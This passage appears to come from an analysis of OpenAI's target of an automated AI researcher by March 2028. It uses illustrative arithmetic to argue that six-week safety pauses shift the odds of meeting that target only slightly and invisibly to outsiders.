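The known pauses were also short. A six-week delay would use up 7% of the about 82 weeks between 6 September 2026 and the end of March 2028. By comparison, changing the assumed doubling time of task length from four months to seven made the illustrative date for a month-long project 17 months later. A company that can't tell whether its system will be ready in early 2028 or the middle of 2029 has little reason to announce a six-week delay.

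A pause lowers the chance of meeting the target. Suppose OpenAI privately gave itself a 50% chance of having an automated researcher by the end of March 2028, and each extra month would add two percentage points. A six-week delay would then reduce the chance to 47%. Several such delays, or a year's wait for better monitoring, could make the target very unlikely while the date on OpenAI's website stayed the same. OpenAI has never published the odds, so nobody outside the company would see them fall.
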